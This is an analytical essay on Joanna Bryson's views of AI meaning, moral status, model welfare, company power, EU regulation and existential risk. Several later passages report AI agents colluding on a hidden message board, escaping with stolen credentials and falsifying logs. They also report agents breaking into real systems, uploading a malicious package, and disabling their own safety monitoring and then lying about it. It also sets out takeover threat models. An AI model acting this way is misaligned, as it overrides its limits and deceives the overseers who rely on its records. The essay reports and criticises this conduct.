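Bryson does not say outright, in the 2023 interview or on the 2026 slides, whether language models understand what they write. But her remarks about meaning put her closer to the models' defenders than her use of "stochastic parrot" suggests. Weil retells a thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. When the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender concludes that words get their meaning from things in the world, which a program trained on text never encounters.

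The computer scientist Christopher Manning thinks this is too narrow and says that the meaning of a word is a description of the contexts in which it appears. Bryson takes almost the same view when she says that a word means how it is used. She agrees with Manning about meaning and, without contradiction, with Bender about the danger of imagining a mind behind the text. She is also careful about words that imply intention. On one slide she writes that a model's false statements are only adequate predictions from a poorly informed part of the data, not lies or hallucinations.

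Agüera y Arcas goes further, arguing that statistics do amount to understanding in any testable sense. He told LaMDA a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob hides them under a cushion while she is out. When he asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered "in the drawer", which requires keeping track of what Alice does not know. He suggests that if nobody can say how real and fake understanding would differ in such tests, people should probably drop the idea of fake understanding.

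Bryson could accept all of this and still deny that LaMDA was a person. Agüera y Arcas thinks we can learn about another being's inner state only by interacting with it, so there is no objective answer to when an "it" becomes a "who". Bryson also thinks inspecting the machine could not settle the question, but she would not let users' impressions settle it either. People respond so strongly to language that their sense of meeting someone in a conversation is the evidence she trusts least. A public decision about who is accountable to whom can take into account the effects on people other than the user.

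In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) writes that language models "do not think, reason or understand", but that they are a new form of agency because they can act successfully and improve without being intelligent. Bryson's position is nearly the reverse, since she calls them intelligent but denies that they are moral agents. Much of the difference is in vocabulary, because her broad "intelligence" is close to what he calls agency. She uses "agent" for anything that causes change, including a chemical, and in the abstract of her May 2026 keynote she distinguishes plain agency from legal and moral agency.

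The remaining disagreement is factual, and Bryson's position has held up better because her argument never depended on these systems being unintelligent. Floridi supported his view with failures from early 2023, such as ChatGPT's inability to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. It is now hard to maintain that such systems do not reason, because an OpenAI model has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson reported in October 2026.

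### Collaborators and tools

Companies increasingly call AI systems "co-workers". Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Bryson object to this in a paper that appeared online in 2023. Its abstract is in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a notice from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn. They argue that collaborators have, or behave as if they have, a similar status, including comparable kinds of intentional action and moral responsibility. They describe a machine's relation to people instead as heteronomy, meaning that at least one human always sets its goals, even if the machine is quite independent in how it pursues them. That human's interests may differ from those of the person working beside the machine. They write that AI at work is mainly an extension of capital, and that the employer will probably own and operate most people's AI "co-workers".

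Some evidence suggests that such language has effects. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies, with 1,128 people in total, that compared stronger and weaker human-like cues such as wording or pictures. The stronger cues made participants more willing to collaborate with an AI in four studies and made no clear difference in the other two. These findings suggest that an employer might like the word "co-worker" because it could make staff more willing to work with an AI. However, the participants only imagined the collaboration, so we cannot infer how they would treat a real system over months.

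The claim that people always choose the ends is harder to maintain for the agents of 2026. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who leads Microsoft's AI division, describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents were each supposed to work in isolation to get the highest score on a benchmark. They built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet with stolen credentials and falsified their logs. Evans and her co-authors are right in the literal sense, because people had chosen the final end, the score. But nobody had chosen the break-in or the cover-up, which became goals along the way. Investigators can still use heteronomy to decide whom to question about such an incident, but it is little help in predicting what the agents will do next.

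### The dispute over model welfare

The question of moral status now affects how companies train their products. Anthropic hired a researcher on AI welfare in September 2024, as Scientific American reported. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants and which it uses in training. The company wrote that it was not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, but thought the issue "live enough to warrant caution". The following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *The New York Times* that the company does not know whether its models are conscious but is open to the idea, according to remarks quoted by the law firm Akerman. When Anthropic retired an old model, Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model. It then gave the model a weekly newsletter, in line with preferences the model had expressed, according to Digital Minds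 Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*.

In his September 2026 essay, Suleyman called this circular because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that says Claude's moral status is uncertain, and people then take Claude's expressed uncertainty as a sign that it may have moral status. He added that consciousness is very likely biological, and that language models lack living things' drive to survive and keep their bodies stable. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* compares interviewing such a model to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky.

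The circularity is a serious objection to the interviews. It also applies in reverse, because a company can train a model to deny that it is conscious. On her slide about language models, Bryson uses "I'm not sentient" as a sample output, next to the word "guardrails". The objection applies less to the work on emotion vectors, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and observed its behavior instead of asking for its opinion. But that work concerns how the states function and cannot show whether Claude feels them.

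Suleyman's larger fear is that it may be impossible to control a system that believes it is conscious and has rights. *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (EconoTimes, 1 December 2026) reported that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures. Suleyman's argument is plausible, but the incident with the 1,200 agents is weak evidence for it. He asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had also believed that people were violating their rights. But they escaped without that belief, so the incident shows that control is a problem whatever a company tells its models about their welfare.

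Bryson does not appear to have commented on the dispute. Her statement that AI expresses capital and culture, "not personality", comes from the abstract of her September 2026 talk. Max Planck Law had posted the abstract by 7 September, nine days before Suleyman's essay. She would presumably share his objection to training a product to present itself as someone. But he calls consciousness the foundation of ethics and law, whereas she bases both on what the members of a society require of one another, so her position does not depend on his claim that consciousness is biological. Under her 2010 rule, Anthropic should build a model whose welfare nobody has to worry about. The rule is less helpful for a model that already exists and whose maker says it cannot rule out owing it something.

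## Where she locates the dangers: company power, misinformation and missing accountability

Bryson holds people and organisations responsible for whatever a chatbot does, and she sees them as the source of the dangers too. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) wrote that her greatest concern about AI was "the false narrative that it can replace humans", along with regimes that have come to value some people's lives less. Most of the specific harms she describes involve company power, the manipulation of citizens or the evasion of blame.

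### Company power

In 2023 Bryson told the Carnegie Council that AI is "an extension of corporate intelligence". A program's maker sets limits on what it will do for users and can change those limits, so one update to a chatbot can alter the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. Bryson (2018) also argued that computing makes individuals more exchangeable, which narrows differences in pay but increases inequality. If a program lets many people do what once took a rare skill, employers can stop paying extra for that skill, and more of the gain goes to whoever owns the program.

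She also worries about language, and told the Carnegie Council that words are the levers people think with and that voice assistants give control of them to corporations, which unintentionally smooth out differences across society. She cited a recent study showing that Danish had become more like English in the five years since voice assistants arrived. She didn't give the study's author or title, and the closest published research gives her claim little support. *A study of usage and usability of intelligent personal assistants* found that only 19.9 per cent of respondents in Denmark used such assistants regularly, and that Siri recognised spoken Danish poorly. Danes also hear English in songs, films and television, and 90 per cent of Danish respondents to a European survey said they could hold a conversation in English. Even if Danish did change in those years, it would be very hard to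 show that voice assistants were the cause.

There is better evidence that people adapt their speech to machines. Leblebici's *Stylizing the Ideal User* describes Turkish-speaking newcomers to Germany who adjusted their English and German to suit Alexa and Siri. Lau's *Alexa, Google Assistant, and Siri's language options* found that the assistants' language settings reinforce standard national languages and the dominance of English. In an experiment reported in Dodd's *Human Interaction with Voice-AI*, however, speakers shifted their speech towards synthetic voices with Indian English accents and away from American ones. Bryson herself has since put the danger in proportion, asking in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor* (2024) whether AI threatened language diversity more than the BBC, *Le Monde* or Hollywood.

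Bryson's newest worry is dependence. In the abstract of her September 2026 talk for Max Planck Law, she wrote that careless use of AI had "created power-transferring dependencies" and promised to explain what this meant for personal, national and continental sovereignty. The abstract does not say who gains the power, but American technology companies are the obvious candidates. In April she complained to the UN that the EU provides at least 20 per cent of their revenue and that they still view it as some form of enemy. A ministry that has built its work around a foreign chatbot has few options if the supplier raises the price, withdraws the model or obeys an order from its own government. Bryson accepts dependence when it is mutual. On her 2026 slides she describes sovereignty as having enough mutual dependencies, so the danger arises when only one side could leave without serious harm.

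### Polarisation and surveillance

Bryson told the Carnegie Council that social media's role in causing polarisation "seems to be exaggerated". She put more blame on bad government and on inequality, which leaves some people with enormous influence and others afraid of losing their homes. Her slides cite a theoretical model she published with Alexander Stewart and Nolan McCarty in 2020. In the model, dealing with outsiders can bring larger gains than dealing with one's own group, but it fails more often. When the economy declines, people who cannot risk a failure retreat into their own group. The slides also report unpublished work on Dutch survey data, in which job loss seemed to make people's feelings about rival parties more extreme.

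This evidence supports economic insecurity as a cause of polarisation, but it does not measure how much social media contribute. Both could easily be causes, and propagandists may find people in financial trouble the easiest to reach.

She is more worried about surveillance. Her example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited data from Facebook users. With enough information about people, she said, a campaign can use AI to find those susceptible to a message and then send a human to persuade them. Her 2023 account identifies the right danger but understates what generative AI adds, because an LLM can also do the persuading. It can hold a different conversation with each of a million people, and many users tell a chatbot things about themselves that no list of "likes" would reveal.

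### Who answers for the damage

In the 2018 article *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI*, Bryson defined trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. Software is not a peer, she argued, so nobody can trust it in this sense. Nor should anyone need to, because a developer can record who wrote which code and why, what data went into the system, how it performed in tests and what it did after release. If the system causes damage, the organisation should be liable unless it can prove that it took proper care. Penalties do not deter software, so a company that could blame its AI's "autonomy" would escape them.

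When people said AI was too complex for this, she replied that human brains are far more inscrutable, yet societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records. She added that after every death caused by a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. An LLM's records are less informative. They can show every command a software agent ran, but nobody can easily read its reasons from the model's billions of numbers. A court can hold the company liable without knowing those reasons, but the company needs them more because it has to prevent the same thing from happening again.

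Bryson wrote in her 2026 slides that AI is often used "to blur accountability", though it need not be. The scandals she listed for the UN in 2024 show that accountability can be blurred without an LLM. The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over false losses reported by its faulty accounting software, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. In both cases, officials believed a computer, and the people accused could not find anyone who would take responsibility for the mistake.

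### Product law and the AI Act

Bryson regards AI as a product, so her main remedy is product law. In 2024 she told the UN that whoever sold the product is responsible for harm unless they can prove that the customer misused it. Her often-quoted remark of February 2023, that the rules recommended for about a decade were "still enough", was about the much narrower issue of plagiarism and attempts to deceive with ChatGPT, according to Hertie School.

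Her slides explain what she thinks each of the EU's main digital laws is for:

- **The General Data Protection Regulation** protects people from manipulation through their personal data. She compares AI's effect on such data to the effect of aeroplanes on airspace, which countries then had to defend.
- **The Digital Services Act** enforces that protection where harm has already appeared, as in recommendation systems and targeted political advertising.
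- **The Digital Markets Act** begins to deal with companies that are too dominant across borders for ordinary competition law.
- **The AI Act** makes developers document and test their systems, and requires those who deploy software that acts autonomously to be capable of doing so responsibly.

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Bryson and a co-author warned that it could become "window-dressing" aimed at a few elite companies. Bryson (2025) later used the phrase "a rock-solid piece of legislation", apparently about the same act.

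A large part of the EU's AI Act does not yet apply. The bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models, including LLMs, followed that August. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. These systems include software that sorts job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits, uses much like the one in the Dutch scandal. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest. In April, Bryson had told the UN that the EU's primary problem was a lack of enforcement, and regulators now cannot enforce the high-risk duties for at least another year.

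She wants services that have to be enormous to work well to be regulated more like public utilities. She told the Carnegie Council that if customers cannot realistically go elsewhere, a government should be more involved in the company, for example by setting prices. In April 2026 she asked the UN to help negotiate treaties on such services, including ways to share their revenue. She pointed out that authorities had once acted against monopolies with as little as 10 per cent of a market, while one company now has about 90 per cent of web search. Her other examples include advertising technology, operating systems and cloud services, but not chatbots. She would rather have many competing suppliers for most AI.

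### A nuclear agency or a climate panel

In *Going Nuclear?* (2023), Backovsky and Bryson called for a central international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The rival model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. According to Lawfare, only the IAEA checks whether anyone is breaking an agreement. Bryson objected to the climate model because the climate exists whether or not anyone regulates it, whereas AI exists only because people engineer it. She told the Carnegie Council that some supporters of a climate-style panel wanted scientists to write reports so that politicians would "have no obligation to do anything for decades".

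Critics of the nuclear model included Afina and Lewis (2023), who argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that nuclear technology and AI are too different. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) described how nuclear safeguards provide confidence that nobody is diverting material to weapons. That confidence is difficult to reproduce for AI, because inspectors cannot count the copies of a computer file the way they can weigh uranium.

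Backovsky and Bryson answered that computing is physical too. It needs chips, buildings and energy, and American export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Their reply is good for training the largest models, which takes huge data centres, but weaker for finished models, which run on far less hardware. They thought the institution mattered more than the technical parallel. The IAEA combines expertise with political independence, and in 2003 its head told the Security Council, against the American position, that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The IAEA also had 13 years to build its skills before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, which is why they wanted an AI agency before there was a treaty to enforce.

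Bryson now seems to want much less from a central authority. In *notes for un global dialogue on ai* (2026), she wrote that the UN "should never attempt to become a weaponisable centralised enforcer". This could conceivably fit with her earlier position if an international agency carried out inspections and national governments imposed the penalties. But she also argued in 2026 that concentrated power makes it easier for companies to capture their regulators, which would count against a central inspectorate too. She does not appear to have explained the change.

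### Hype and the timing of ChatGPT

Bryson told the Carnegie Council that some people who spoke of AI becoming a person sincerely believed it, while others were "just trying to distract regulators". She felt that the way generative AI was released was related to the EU's efforts to finish the AI Act, then added, "Maybe I am being overly paranoid".

The dates fit only loosely. The EU's member governments agreed their joint position on the act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but the EU worked on the law from April 2021 to December 2023, so almost any release in that period would have come close to some stage of it. There is also a simpler explanation. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had ordered in mid-November that the chatbot be ready in two weeks, partly because they feared a rival would release one first.

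The evidence that companies lobby the EU is much stronger. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Bryson co-wrote *Spamming the Regulator* (2023), a study of a new lobbying strategy in EU competition cases. Neither is evidence that anyone timed a product launch to confuse lawmakers. If that was the plan, it backfired, because ChatGPT's fame led the European Parliament to add duties for the makers of such models.

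Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) hold a milder version of Bryson's suspicion that does not require a plot. They argue in *Expert Comment* that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth. When Gulan (2026) asked Bryson about a summit called "AI for Good", she said she worried about "ethics washing", since everyone uses AI. But her resistance to hype has led her to underrate the technology. In 2024 she told the UN that generative AI was then a "relatively unimportant" part of automation, a description that no longer holds.

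### Whether AI is an existential threat

In Inquirer's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023), a story from the news agency AFP, Bryson said she could imagine someone working out how to spread a poison like anthrax more quickly. "But it's not an existential threat," she said. "It's just a horrible, awful weapon." According to Hertie School's summary, *Joanna Bryson comments on Artificial Intelligence in international media* (2023), she wanted such a weapon monitored and regulated. An engineered virus that spread easily would be a harder case for her than anthrax, which hardly ever passes from one person to another.

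Four months later she spoke at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, for the motion that AI is an existential threat. Leahy (2023), who runs the AI alignment company Conjecture, opened for the same side in *This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat*. Bryson's CV lists her as the team's invited "anchor" but does not record what she argued. She probably meant that people could cause a catastrophe with AI's help. Her 2026 slides suggest one route, in which mystification of AI feeds inequality, which feeds political collapse, and societies lose the capacity to deal with environmental crises. In April 2026 she asked the UN for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", and the word "itself" is consistent with this reading. Guests in such debates also sometimes argue for views they do not hold, so her appearance is weak evidence of a change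 of mind.

Researchers who fear losing control of AI worry about a different danger. *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*, a 2023 debate in which the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio spoke for the motion, describes it as powerful AIs pursuing goals opposed to humanity's interests and survival. Bryson's slides trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this account, a machine that can improve itself gets better at doing so, so its abilities grow faster and faster, and it does unintended harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The machine doesn't need to be malicious, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it has more resources and isn't switched off.

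Bryson has two main replies to the fear that a superintelligent AI will take over. In *ethics and policy of technology*, she says that people wrongly expect whatever is smartest to "win", although calculators are better than us at mathematics and "don't even take over our pockets". This was a fair answer to anyone who thought that intelligence alone brings power, but AI agents now make plans and act on other computers, which calculators do not. Her other reply is that the intelligence explosion has already happened, and that it is us. People equipped with writing and machines, which she counts as AI, have turned wild species and fossil fuels into more people and fewer species. One slide reads "We're the Paperclips". This is persuasive as history but an odd reason for reassurance, because it implies that a capable system can do enormous damage that nobody chose, as people did to other species.

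### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2024 Bryson suggested the UN should say that a rogue AI system temporarily escaping control "cannot be entirely ruled out". She compared this to flash crashes, sudden stock-market falls that people had so far resolved quickly. Two years later, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems without authorisation.

According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-insurance data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases of its Claude models breaking into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.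 One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Bryson is right about who had to answer for the breach. Australia's prime minister called it "completely unacceptable", and OpenAI had to explain it. The Anthropic cases also began with the kind of human error that her rules on testing and due diligence are meant to prevent. But while a flash crash happens in public, the three-month delay shows that accountability here depends on somebody disclosing what happened.

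The researchers who fear loss of control are right that neither company had instructed its agents to do this. Another case supports them more strongly. ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one had then falsely denied it. Bryson's accountability scheme relies on records of what a system did, and an agent that interferes with its own monitoring damages those records. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity's survival. They are evidence that agents can escape their operators' control, but they don't show how bad the consequences could become.

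Liability also has a limit, because it deters companies best when they could afford to pay for the harm they cause. In 2024 Bryson told the UN that governments address known harms, so it is normal for regulation to lag behind a technology. That lag is sensible for harms a society can survive and learn from. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility cannot accept it, because nobody would be left to collect damages or improve the rules. The parts of her programme relevant to this risk are those that apply before release, such as testing and inspection.

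She comes closest to these researchers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as they should. In 2023 she told the Carnegie Council that it made no sense to write down what is ethical and build it into a machine as a "straitjacket", because people keep revising their ethics. She defined the problem instead as making sure that systems do "some combination of what their developers and their users want". In April 2026 she said that AI must express its operators' intentions so that others can hold the operators to account for what they do with it. This resembles the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, in which an aligned AI is trying to do what its operator wants.

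By her definition, the agents of 2026 were misaligned, and assigning blame does not solve the technical problem of making them do what their operators intend. Her definition also leaves out people who are neither developers nor users, such as the Australians whose data the portal held. When a developer and a user both want to do something harmful, a perfectly aligned system will help them, and only the law protects everyone else.
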